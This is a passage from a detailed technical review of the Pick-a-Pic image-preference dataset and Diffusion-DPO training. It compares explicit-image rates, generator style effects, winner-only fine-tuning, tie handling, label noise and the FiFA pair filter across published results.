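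CarperAI's subset is meant to contain only safe prompts, though one begins "A risqué picture". According to CarperAI's Hugging Face page, the subset has 336,000 rows, 58% of the v1 training set. CarperAI may have removed some rows for reasons other than explicit content, so the missing 42% is not an estimate of how much of v1 is explicit.

Some researchers have trained on Pick-a-Pic but kept its prompts out of their user studies. Li and colleagues used HPSv2 prompts in their study because they found some Pick-a-Pic prompts suggestive or otherwise inappropriate. Wu, Ruan and colleagues did the same in 2025, and explain that they still trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 to compare their method fairly with earlier ones.

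### Does training make explicit images more common?

Li and colleagues ran an automatic safety checker, built on CLIP, on images from SD1.5 before and after training on v2. It flagged these shares as explicit or otherwise unsuitable:

| Model | Pick-a-Pic test prompts | HPSv2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| After Diffusion-KTO | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| After Diffusion-DPO | 5.8% | 1.3% |

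Li and colleagues call the increase from Diffusion-DPO marginal. It is 1.4 percentage points on Pick-a-Pic prompts, while switching from HPSv2 prompts to Pick-a-Pic prompts adds 3.4 points even without training. They don't give the number of images. If they checked one for each of the 500 test prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised the count from 22 to 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

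Yang and colleagues found that harmful images increased by "at least" 30% after training on the full v2 dataset for all three prompts they tested: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". They generated 200 images for each prompt. Three of the authors labelled every image as harmful or not, counting nudity, vulgarity and anything else they considered harmful, and the majority label was used.

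Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the 30% increase is relative or in percentage points, and they show the underlying rates only in a bar chart. If the original model produced 40 harmful images out of 200 (20%), a relative increase of 30% would bring the total to 52, while an increase of 30 percentage points would bring it to 100. Chance could explain 12 extra images on a single prompt, though less easily on all three, but it could not explain 60 extra images.

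Whether the two studies disagree also depends on the unit. In relative terms, the rise from 4.4% to 5.8% is 32%, and the rise from 1.0% to 1.3% is 30%. If Yang and colleagues mean a relative increase, their minimum is about what the automatic checker found. If they mean percentage points, their increase is more than twenty times as large.

Even a gap that large could have ordinary causes, and the choice of prompts is probably the most important. Li and colleagues averaged over a whole test set, where many prompts describe things like dragons, cars or landscapes. Yang and colleagues asked only for women, and chose "a hot girl" because it was more likely to produce sexual images. If training added 30 points on one prompt in twenty and nothing on the rest, the average would rise by 1.5 points, almost exactly what Li and colleagues measured.

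The two methods also count different things. A CLIP-based checker typically flags an image when its CLIP embedding is close enough to those of certain unwanted concepts. An image can become more revealing without crossing that threshold, even though a person may already call it vulgar. The hand labels could be biased, because the labellers were testing their own method against the full dataset and don't mention hiding which model made each image. The models may also differ, since Li and colleagues tested SD1.5, while the sample images that Yang and colleagues show come from SDXL.

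Yang and colleagues also report that the model trained on their filtered subset produced fewer harmful images than the original model. The filter favours prompts that GPT-3.5 rated highly, which makes explicit prompts less likely to be selected. But the filtered run also used 5,000 pairs instead of 850,000 and, for SDXL, a tenth as many training steps. Less training could explain why harmful images did not increase, but not why they decreased, so the choice of pairs probably had some effect. A filter that rates only the text would still miss pairs like the one for "Japanese redhead woman", which has a harmful image despite its harmless prompt.

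## Can pairs made by older Stable Diffusion models improve a newer model?

Kirstain and colleagues generated the images in Pick-a-Pic with Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD2.1), Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early variants of SDXL, and varied the guidance scale for each. The choices for the v1 test prompts cover four generators at about eleven guidance scales each, for a total of 45 combinations. The finished version of SDXL and models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out later, so researchers who train them on Pick-a-Pic are using images from earlier models.

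### What a preference for one generator teaches

The app could pair images from different generators. If it picked each image's generator at random from the four, with equal chances, three-quarters of the pairs would mix two generators. Users usually preferred Dreamlike to SD2.1, and they preferred some guidance scales to others, so a label can reflect the generator's look as well as how well the image fits the prompt.

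Suppose Dreamlike wins 65 of 100 pairs against SD2.1. The same differences in colour, lighting and texture between the two generators recur in all 100 pairs, while the content varies. Diffusion-DPO pushes the model towards Dreamlike's look in 65 pairs and away from it in 35, a net push of 30 pairs. The training signal about content, such as castles or faces, doesn't add up in one direction like this. The model may therefore learn to imitate Dreamlike's look sooner than it learns to follow prompts.

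The labels in this example are correct. If people like Dreamlike's look, they will like a model's pictures more after it learns that look. But a model that already makes better pictures than Dreamlike has little to gain from learning it.

Kirstain and colleagues used Elo ratings to rank the 45 combinations from users' choices, then from each scoring model's choices. PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.31 for CLIP's. Much of the ranking isn't peculiar to the app's users, since HPS reached 0.67 after training on other people's choices.

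In a smaller test, Kirstain and colleagues made images for 100 MS-COCO captions with SD1.5, SD2.1 and Dreamlike, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. They had people rank the results and compared the ranking with FID, a measure of how closely a set of images resembles real photographs. The correlation was −0.90, which means that the settings people liked best tended to produce the images least like photographs. They suspect the guidance scale is responsible, because higher scales make more vivid pictures. Diffusion-DPO may therefore make a model's images more vivid but less realistic.

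Each record names the generators of its two images. Researchers could therefore train one model on pairs from a single generator and another on mixed pairs to see how much of the gain comes from the generator's visual style.

### Copying winners or comparing them with losers

Zhang and colleagues trained SD1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2 in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning on the winners and by Diffusion-DPO. Three other papers make similar comparisons:

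- Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SUDO*, replace the human-rejected images with automatically chosen losers.
- Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, introduce a different preference loss, called DMPO.
- Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, change how the weight of a pair falls as the model learns it.

The table gives average ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

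| Paper | Model | Before training | Winners only | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SD1.5 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Peng and colleagues | SD1.5 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DMPO paper | SD1.5 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| *Linear-DPO* | SD1.5 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Zhang and colleagues | SDXL | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Peng and colleagues | SDXL | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| DMPO paper | SDXL | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

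Fine-tuning on only the preferred images scores higher than Diffusion-DPO for SD1.5 in all four papers, but Diffusion-DPO scores higher for SDXL in all three papers that tested it. The Diffusion-DPO results are not fully independent, because Peng and colleagues and the DMPO paper both tested the publicly released checkpoints.

A simplified example shows why the order might reverse. Image quality is on a single scale, with SD1.5's own images at 3, the losers at 4, the winners at 5 and SDXL's own images at 6. The example assumes that each image pulls or pushes the model in proportion to its distance from the model, as a squared error would.

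| Model | Pull towards winners | Push away from losers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, at 3 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| SDXL, at 6 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Fine-tuning on winners depends only on how much better or worse they are than the model's own images, so it improves SD1.5 a lot and makes SDXL worse. Diffusion-DPO uses the difference in quality between winner and loser, which doesn't depend on the model's starting quality. It helps SD1.5 less than fine-tuning does because the losers are also better than SD1.5's own images, and pushing the model away from them does some harm. It can help SDXL because the pair still shows the direction of improvement.

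*Linear-DPO* derives the same structure from the real loss. Each update is a fine-tuning step on the winner minus one on the loser, with the difference multiplied by the gradient weight. Flaws that both images share, such as low resolution, therefore tend to cancel, whereas a model trained only on the winners would copy them.

Peng and colleagues also attribute SDXL's decline to the winners, which they say are not clearly better than SDXL's own images. Judged by PickScore, their SD1.5 trained only on winners beat the original SD1.5 on 75% of prompts, but their SDXL trained only on winners beat the original SDXL on only 19%. In *Linear-DPO*, SDXL's PickScore also fell from 22.3 to 21.7 after training on winners, but rose to 22.7 after Diffusion-DPO. Zhang and colleagues and the DMPO paper found small gains from training on winners alone. The papers used different training settings, and a longer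 or stronger run would pull SDXL further towards the older images.

The *SUDO* method gives more direct evidence that the comparison matters. It keeps Pick-a-Pic's winners but uses a random image from the training set as each loser, so the loser usually doesn't fit the prompt. Half the training objective is still ordinary fine-tuning on the winner. Using the same winners that had lowered SDXL's ImageReward to 0.31, SUDO raised it to 1.04, compared with 0.81 for Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DPO scored higher on PickScore, though, by 22.6 to 22.3. The choice of loser also matters. When Peng and colleagues used blurred copies of the winners as losers on SD1.5, ImageReward reached only 0.04, compared with 0.71 for random images.

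The advantage of winner-only training on SD1.5 is less certain than the scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues report that the winner-only model's images look poor despite scoring well. In their test, Diffusion-DPO had a slightly higher PickScore (21.05 against 20.88), though the winner-only model had the higher PickScore in the other three papers.

Comparison has its own risk because the model has to extrapolate from the difference between 4 and 5, and no image in the example shows what quality 7 looks like. The reference model and the falling gradient weight slow this extrapolation but don't ensure that it produces good images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that images from Diffusion-DPO became oversaturated or distorted as training went on. The loss kept improving even while the model's denoising error on the winners rose.

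### Do the pairs teach a model to count?

ImageReward and PickScore may simply reward a look that people like. GenEval instead uses short prompts about objects, numbers, colours and positions, and checks automatically whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduced a method called LPO, gives these percentages for Diffusion-DPO:

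| GenEval category | SD1.5 | SD1.5 with DPO | SDXL | SDXL with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.5 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Two objects | 37.1 | 38.4 | 63.4 | 76.5 |
| Counting | 34.7 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
| Colours | 75.5 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 88.8 |
| Position | 3.8 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Right colour on each object | 6.8 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 25.8 |
| Overall | 42.6 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 57.8 |

Training on the pairs thus seems to change more than the style of SDXL's images. Both models also improved in all eight categories of T2I-CompBench++, a second test of prompt-following, and SDXL's colour score rose from 0.58 to 0.69.

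SDXL may have gained more because it already had abilities it used unreliably, whereas SD1.5 lacked them. But SDXL also received far more training. According to the LPO paper, Diffusion-DPO took 2,560 GPU hours for SDXL and 240 for SD1.5.

SDXL's starting score in the LPO paper looks low. Before training, SDXL counted worse than SD1.5 and was less reliable at drawing a single object. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) lists the untrained SDXL at 55% overall and 41% for counting, but its SD1.5 scores agree with the LPO paper's. The LPO paper used only 20 steps to generate its images, which may have hurt the untrained SDXL. Part of the 8.4-point gain could therefore be recovery from unfavourable settings. A fair check would test SDXL before and after training at the settings that gave 55%.

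### Flow-matching models

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use flow matching. It mixes a clean image x₀ and pure noise x₁ along a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The network predicts the velocity, x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the image to the noise. Generation follows the predicted velocity backwards.

Flow-matching models normally generate images without any randomness, so no step has a probability for the DPO loss to compare. *Linear-DPO* replaces this process with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every noise level. The loss then has the same form as for older diffusion models, except that it uses errors in the predicted velocity instead of the predicted noise. Researchers can therefore train flow-matching models on Pick-a-Pic without changing the pairs.

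Image pairs made by older models can raise the preference scores of a model released more than a year later. The DMPO paper reports that DPO training on Pick-a-Pic v2 raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's ImageReward score from 0.98 to 1.22 on the dataset's own test prompts, and all the other scores rose too. On HPSv2 prompts, every score rose except CLIP, which fell slightly from 0.373 to 0.372.

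Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, repeated the experiment and added DeQA, a network that rates the visual quality of an image. Their results on PartiPrompts allow a comparison between a weak and a strong model:

| Measure | SD1.5 | SD1.5 with DPO | SD3.5 Medium | SD3.5 Medium with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.34 | 21.58 | 22.54 | 22.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
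| HPSv3 | 5.69 | 6.48 | 8.97 | 9.41 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.47 | 5.60 | 5.62 |
| DeQA | 3.70 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 3.88 |

Every gain is smaller for the newer model, and its DeQA score, which measures image quality, falls. Preference scores such as ImageReward don't show this decline. On DrawBench, another set of prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.79 to 0.97 while DeQA fell from 4.09 to 3.96.

Chen and colleagues blame the images, and show winners from Pick-a-Pic v2 with deformed details or unnatural colours. When both images in a pair have the same flaw, the pair doesn't train the model to avoid it. In a separate test, they trained SD1.5 on winners from different sources using the same procedure. Winners from Pick-a-Pic slightly lowered the model's DeQA score, which measures visual quality, from 3.70 to 3.68, while popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai raised it to 4.01.

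The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The DMPO paper found that DPO raised the ImageReward of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PartiPrompts by 0.29, almost three times the gain Chen and colleagues measured with the same model and dataset. The DMPO paper doesn't report DeQA, so the larger gain may have come with a larger loss of visual quality, or with none.

Some researchers have stopped using Pick-a-Pic for newer models. *Linear-DPO* trains SD1.5 and SDXL on it but switches to a subset of HPDv3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, because Pick-a-Pic's low resolution and limited visual quality might limit the stronger model. The subset includes images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium itself and from FLUX. The paper doesn't train the same model on Pick-a-Pic for comparison, so it doesn't test this concern. The LPO paper also describes Pick-a-Pic's images as generally low in quality but still uses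 the dataset to train its reward model. To train the generator, LPO creates new images with the current model. Chen and colleagues use real photographs as winners.

Better images may not be enough to improve prompt-following. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* reports that DPO raised overall GenEval scores only from 68% to 69% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 65% to 66% for FLUX. These figures don't compare datasets, so they can't show whether the pairs or the training method limited the gain.

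### Few-step generators

Other new models, such as SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-DMD2, are derived from SDXL but produce an image in a few passes through the network instead of dozens. Diffusion-DPO is hard to apply to such models because they often lack the step-by-step probabilities that it compares.

*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing probabilities from samples. For each prompt, it draws 12 images from the model in training and 12 from the frozen reference model. A separate network converts these images and the stored pair into lists of features. The more closely a model's images cluster around the winner, the higher its estimated probability of producing the winner, and the same applies to the loser. These estimates go into the ordinary DPO loss. The method generates new images during training, but all the preference labels come from Pick-a-Pic v2.

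Lee and colleagues asked people to rate images for 80 prompts:

| Model | Match to prompt | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| With DrPO | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| With PSO | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| With FestDPO | 4.20 | 3.86 |

DrPO and PSO are two other ways to train few-step generators on preference pairs. All three methods used the same dataset, but the gain in visual appeal across them ranged from 0.01 to 0.71, so a poor result on Pick-a-Pic doesn't by itself prove that the pairs are too old.

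The human ratings are stronger evidence of a benefit than scores from PickScore, which was trained on data from the same app. But SDXL-Turbo may not make better images than the older models that generated the dataset, because few-step models often give up some quality for speed. Many of Pick-a-Pic's winning images may still be better than SDXL-Turbo's, as they are better than SD1.5's.

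## How reliable are the labels, and what do wrong ones cost?

About one in eight training examples in Pick-a-Pic v1 is a tie. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, the paper behind LPO, counts 71,907 ties (12.3%) and 511,840 pairs with a winner among the 583,747 examples. The Diffusion-DPO loss needs a winner and a loser, so researchers usually drop the ties before training. *ToPO* (2026) drops 107,747 of the 959,040 examples in v2 (11.2%) for this reason and keeps 851,293.

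### What a tie can mean

A user may declare a tie because the two images look alike, because both are good, because neither is usable, or because each is better in a different respect. *EditReward* (2025), which trains a scoring model for edited images, found that when two images tie overall, one often follows the instruction better while the other looks better.

The LPO paper gives a rough idea of how common such trade-offs are in Pick-a-Pic. To select ties for training its reward model, the LPO team required the two images to have nearly equal aesthetic scores, CLIP scores and VQAScores. (VQAScore uses a vision-language model to judge whether an image shows what the prompt describes.) Only 8,537 ties (12%) met all three conditions. The percentage depends on how strict the limits were, but it suggests that most ties in v1 are not between near-identical images.

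Some pairs labeled with a winner are probably ties. Picking an image brought up a new one, so users who wanted to see more had a reason to pick even when they had no preference, unless marking a tie also brought up a new image. *PLC-DPO* (2026) accounts for this possibility in language-model data by estimating how likely each pair is to be correctly labeled, labeled the wrong way round, or a tie.

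### How to train on a tie

Kirstain and colleagues kept the ties when they trained PickScore. When the first image scores d higher than the second, PickScore gives it a probability σ(d) of being preferred. The training target is the stored label, so each image in a tie has a target of 0.5. The loss on a tie is zero when the scores are equal and rises as the gap between them grows. At d = 3, the loss is 0.855, and the gradient pulls the scores together with a weight of σ(3) − 0.5 = 0.453.

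*EditReward* instead turns each suitable tie into two training examples with opposite labels. If the loss uses one score per image, this is the same as training on the tie twice with the half-and-half target.

The half-and-half target would also work in Diffusion-DPO, with the number inside the sigmoid replacing d. That number starts at zero, so ties would have no effect at first. Later, they would keep the model from favouring one image in a tied pair over the other.

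Another approach is to give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed a model of this type in 1967:

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + k·e^r(B))

P(B wins) has the same formula with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. At k = 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses k = 5 for a scoring model of generated videos. Two videos with equal rewards then tie 67% of the time. With a reward difference of 3, the better video wins 80% of the time and ties 19% of the time. *Reward Lightning* reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often gave tied videos quite different rewards, while the version with ties kept the differences near zero.

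A model trained without ties seems to lose examples of pairs that should have a small reward difference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preferences. That paper had no human-annotated data with ties, which it describes as expensive to collect, but Pick-a-Pic v2 contains more than 100,000 ties.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts the Rao-Kupper model, and a similar one by Davidson, to DPO for language models. In the Rao-Kupper version, an image's probability of winning is σ(d − log k), where d is its lead over the other image. It therefore needs a lead of log k, or 1.6 at k = 5, to have an even chance of winning. Nobody appears to have published a test of a tie-aware DPO loss on image pairs, so it is unknown how much dropping Pick-a-Pic's ties harms training.

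### Five sources of label noise

A label is noise if it doesn't match the preference the training is meant to teach. The simplest cause is a slip, such as clicking on the wrong image. Zhang and colleagues show a pair for the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water" and consider the recorded loser obviously better in both quality and match to the prompt. They treat the label as an error, although they couldn't ask the user.

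Users who rush or act maliciously also produce bad labels. The ban on implausibly fast judging couldn't catch someone who deliberately chose the worse image at a normal speed, and nobody appears to have counted the malicious labels in Pick-a-Pic. Kirstain and colleagues don't estimate how common careless judging was or report how many users they banned. Their log covers 6,394 users and the v1 training set only 4,375, but the number of bans can't be worked out from that gap because it also reflects the content filter, the held-out prompts and choices collected after the team prepared v1.

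Differences in taste affect labels even when everyone is careful. Zhang and colleagues asked 25 people of different ages and genders to compare two images from Pick-a-Pic for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left image, but the recorded winner is the right one, which the other seven preferred. Two participants picked at random would have agreed only 58% of the time. Because the sample is small, the share of a wider population that prefers the left image could be anywhere from barely half to about 86%.

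Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) argue in *PAL* that such disagreement comes partly from systematic differences between people. Their model represents each person's taste as an ideal point in a space of image features, and the person tends to prefer whichever image is closer to that point. If they're right, more labels would give a better estimate of how many people share each taste, but wouldn't reduce the differences between tastes.

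A single label also has to cover several qualities. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, by Liang, Yuan and colleagues, shows two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image arranges the animals better, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body, and the other image has better details. The label is right as an overall judgement but wrong about detail, so whether it counts as noise depends on what the researcher wants the model to learn.

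Finally, the user may have wanted something the prompt doesn't mention. Someone who typed "A city alleyway" while imagining a rainy night would reject a sunny alleyway, even if it was well made. The choice is correct for that user, but the model gets only the prompt, so it can't learn when to add rain.

Asking the same user to judge a pair again would expose many slips, because a careful person would usually correct them. Differences in taste and unstated wishes would stay hidden, because they would lead the user to the same choice. Asking other people would reveal disagreement but not its cause. Pick-a-Pic has neither kind of repeat judgement, so nobody can say how much each source contributes to unreliable labels.

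### Why 68% agreement doesn't mean 32% wrong labels

The closest thing to an independent check on the labels is the 500-pair test, in which outside annotators scored 68.0% and PickScore scored 70.5%, compared with 56.8% for chance. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and no points if it is the wrong image.

This rule explains why chance is above 50%. Picking an image at random scores 50% on average, but always answering "tie" gets a full point for every tie and half a point for every other pair. If 68 of the 500 pairs were ties, always answering "tie" would score (68 + 216) / 500, or exactly 56.8%. The tie rate would then be 13.6%, close to the 12.3% in the training set, so this is probably where the chance figure comes from. The aesthetic score also reached 56.8%, which suggests it did best when it predicted a tie for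 every pair.

The annotators' 68.0% corresponds to 340 points out of 500. Kirstain and colleagues don't report how often the annotators answered "tie", and the number of outright contradictions depends on it. Assuming 68 ties in the test set:

| Annotators' use of ties | Same image as the user | Opposite image | Contradictions among the 432 pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 306 | 126 | 29% |
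| On 100 pairs, 14 of them tied by the user | 256 | 90 | 21% |

Both rows give 340 points. In the second row, the annotators lose 70 points without contradicting any choice, because a tie on only one side loses them half a point.

A contradiction also doesn't show that the user was wrong. Suppose that for a typical pair, 82% of people would prefer one image and 18% the other. Two people chosen at random would then disagree 2 × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 30%, of the time. That is about the rate in the first row, without anyone making a mistake. The same calculation applies if every pair has a right answer and users and annotators each independently miss it 18% of the time. Even then, 18% of the labels would be wrong, not 32%. Users' unstated wishes would add disagreement without making any label wrong.

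Agreement can also hide errors. If the user and the annotator both overlook a sixth finger, the test counts their choices as a match. The test therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of wrong labels.

The scoring rule may also have helped PickScore beat the annotators. The best strategy is to name an image only if it has more than a 50% chance of being the user's choice, and to answer "tie" otherwise. Kirstain and colleagues used the validation set to tune each scoring model's threshold for predicting ties. They let the annotators choose ties too, but did not adjust their answers in this way. An annotator who guessed on difficult pairs would have lost points that answering "tie" could have saved.

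### When the winner scores lower than the loser

Scoring models can check far more pairs than people can. The LPO paper compared winners and losers in v1 and found that:

- nearly half of the winners have a lower aesthetic score than the loser;
- about 40% have a lower CLIP score, and about 40% a lower VQAScore, both of which measure the match to the prompt;
- over 70% are lower on at least one of the aesthetic and CLIP scores.

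The last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the other two. If half of the winners score lower on aesthetics and 40% score lower on CLIP, and the two are unrelated, then 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% will score lower on at least one. Completely random labels would give 75%.

The aesthetic score predicted users' choices no better than chance in the agreement test, so we would expect it to disagree with about half of the labels. That doesn't mean half of the labels are wrong, because the score may be a poor measure of what these users like, or they may have cared more about other things. Liang and colleagues say it is hard to measure how often overall and aesthetic preferences disagree, partly because one image can be better in some aesthetic respects and worse in others.

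These conflicts can still make training harder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, analyse their effect on Diffusion-DPO for one quality at a time, such as composition. Let p be the share of pairs in which the winner is better on that quality, and q the share in which it is worse. Let m and n be the average size of the training update in those two groups. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the push on that quality is at least

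p × q × (m + n)²

With 40% of pairs in conflict, p × q is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. With 10% in conflict, it would be 0.09. The average push is p × m − q × n, so if the updates are equally large in both groups, a 40% conflict rate reduces the push to a fifth of what it would be without conflicts. The model can still improve, but more slowly and less steadily.

Heavy noise can also make a label wrong even if it was correct for the finished images, a problem the LPO paper raises for its own reward model. An image may win because of its fine detail despite matching the prompt less well. Once training adds enough noise to hide that detail, the loser may be the better of the two noisy images. The same can happen in Diffusion-DPO, which trains on noisy versions of the labelled images.

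### Flipping labels on purpose

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by training SD1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2 after swapping the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain in ImageReward disappeared.

| Model | Flipped labels | ImageReward | PickScore | ImageReward gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | Untrained | −0.15 | 20.58 | – |
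| SD1.5 | 0% | 0.16 | 21.05 | 0% |
| SD1.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 20.91 | 35% |
| SD1.5 | 20% | 0.00 | 20.83 | 52% |
| SD1.5 | 30% | −0.05 | 20.72 | 68% |
| SDXL | Untrained | 0.51 | 22.10 | – |
| SDXL | 0% | 0.87 | 22.52 | 0% |
| SDXL | 10% | 0.79 | 22.53 | 22% |
| SDXL | 20% | 0.70 | 22.38 | 47% |
| SDXL | 30% | 0.66 | 22.20 | 58% |

SD1.5 also declined steadily on the aesthetic score and HPS. For SDXL, flipping the first 10% of labels seems to leave PickScore unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues give the score without flips as 22.52 in one place and 22.62 in another. If 22.62 is correct, PickScore falls at every step.

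With 30% of the labels reversed, both models still scored higher on both measures than they had before training. Zhang and colleagues describe the eventual result as a total deterioration in performance and cite SD1.5's negative ImageReward at 30%, but that score was even lower before training.

Flipped pairs cancel out correct ones, which explains most of the lost gain. Suppose 100 pairs all push the model in the same direction. If 10 are flipped, 90 still push that way and 10 push the opposite way, leaving a net push of 80. With 20 flips it is 60, and with 30 it is 40. The gain should therefore shrink by about 20%, 40% and 60%. SDXL's losses of 22%, 47% and 58% are close to this, while SD1.5 lost 8 to 15 percentage points more.

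The extra loss on SD1.5 could be due to the Diffusion-DPO objective itself, which gives a wrong label more weight than a right one once the model has learned the majority view. Li, Yang and colleagues show in *α-DPO* that DPO has a related weakness. DPO is equivalent to minimizing the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to anything in the data, including wrong labels. The difference between the two models could also be due to chance, because Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

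The steady decline shows that the gain depends on which image is labeled the winner, not merely on exposure to the images. ImageReward was trained on other annotators' choices, so the drop in its scores also suggests that Pick-a-Pic's labels partly reflect preferences that people outside the app share.

### Random flips and real errors

The row with 0% flips still contains noise, because it uses the original labels. If 10% of those were already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels would make 26% wrong rather than 30%, since some flips would correct existing errors. The net push would fall from 80 to 48, which is still a 40% loss. Under this simple model, random flips remove the same share of the gain however many labels were already wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how much noise Pick-a-Pic already contains, or how much better a model would be with perfect labels.

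Random flips also affect every type of pair equally, but Zhang and colleagues point out that real noise probably depends on factors such as how hard the choice is and how good the images are. This matters because the number inside the sigmoid settles, for each pair separately, at the logarithm of the ratio of labels for image A to labels against it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows this for language models.

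Suppose 90% of people would prefer A in every pair, and 20% of all labels are flipped. The table compares flips that are spread evenly with flips that all fall on one quarter of the pairs:

| Pairs | Flipped labels | Labels in favour of A | Number inside the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, flips spread evenly | 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Three quarters of the pairs | 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| The other quarter | 80% | 26% | −1.05 |

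Flipped labels spread evenly across the pairs weaken every preference but don't reverse any, as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. When the same number of flips is concentrated in one quarter of the pairs, the model learns the wrong preference for that quarter and the right one, at full strength, for the rest. An average score over many prompts could hide the errors.

Real label noise could do less or more harm than the experiment's random flips suggest. It could do less because users probably slip most often when the two images are about equally good, and reversing such a pair does little harm. Random flips also reverse pairs with an obvious winner, which careful users rarely get wrong. Real noise could do more harm if many users share a habit, such as quickly picking the more vivid image without checking it against the prompt. Their mistakes would then all push the model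 in the same direction, and collecting more labels from the same users wouldn't cancel them out.

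## Which pairs are worth keeping?

Researchers can't ask Pick-a-Pic's users to judge their images again, so to get cleaner pairs they have to choose among the stored ones. FiFA, a filter by Yang and colleagues, keeps about 5,000 of the 850,000 non-tied pairs in v2. SD1.5 scored higher after training on this subset than on the full set, and SDXL scored about the same with a hundredth of the computation.

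FiFA selects pairs mainly by preference margin, the difference between the scores that a scoring model gives the two images. Using PickScore, Yang and colleagues found that most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 have small margins. In their examples for a prompt about a cat knight, one image in a high-margin pair has a cat and the other doesn't. In low-margin pairs, the two images usually differ only in style, so another person could easily make the opposite choice.

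A small margin can also mean that PickScore did not detect something the user saw, such as a sixth finger. PickScore predicts about 70% of users' choices, so its margin is only an approximate measure of how clear the choice was to the user.

### How FiFA ranks the pairs

FiFA gives every pair an importance score:

importance = |r(winner) − r(loser)| + α × rating + γ × log(distance)

Here r is the PickScore of an image, and the rating is GPT-3.5's score for the prompt, from 0 to 10. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the distance is between the prompt's list and that of one of its nearest neighbours among all the prompts. Yang and colleagues set both weights, α and γ, to 0.5. They sort the pairs by importance and keep the top 5,000, with at most five per prompt.

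The distance term approximates the entropy of the chosen prompts, a measure of how widely they are spread. Finding the subset with the highest entropy would take far too long, so FiFA compares each prompt with the whole dataset. A prompt with many close neighbours therefore scores lower even if none of those neighbours is chosen.

Five invented pairs show how the terms trade off:

| Pair | Margin | Rating | Distance | Importance |
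|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed, unusual prompt | 3.0 | 8 | 0.80 | 6.89 |
| B: good prompt with many near-copies | 3.5 | 8 | 0.05 | 6.00 |
| C: one-word prompt | 5.0 | 3 | 0.30 | 5.90 |
| D: explicit prompt | 6.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 5.74 |
| E: excellent prompt, close call | 0.4 | 9 | 0.80 | 4.79 |

For pair A, the sum is 3.0 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × log(0.80) = 6.89. By margin alone, the order would be D, C, B, A, E. The full formula reverses the first four, but the explicit prompt still ranks above the close call. A prompt rating of 0 lowers a pair's score by at most five points compared with a perfect rating, and a large enough margin can make up for that. Excluding all explicit prompts requires a separate rule.

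The example uses the scale on which a typical image has a PickScore of about 21. Yang and colleagues don't say which scale the formula uses, and some software reports the same score as 0.21. On that smaller scale, the rating would far outweigh the margin, but their results suggest that it didn't. With the distance term switched off, the average rating of the selected prompts rose gradually with α, from 5.71 at zero to 6.55 at 0.1, 7.84 at 0.5 and 8.30 at 1.0.

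### Scores, hours and votes

Yang and colleagues compared the filtered subset with the full data on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts:

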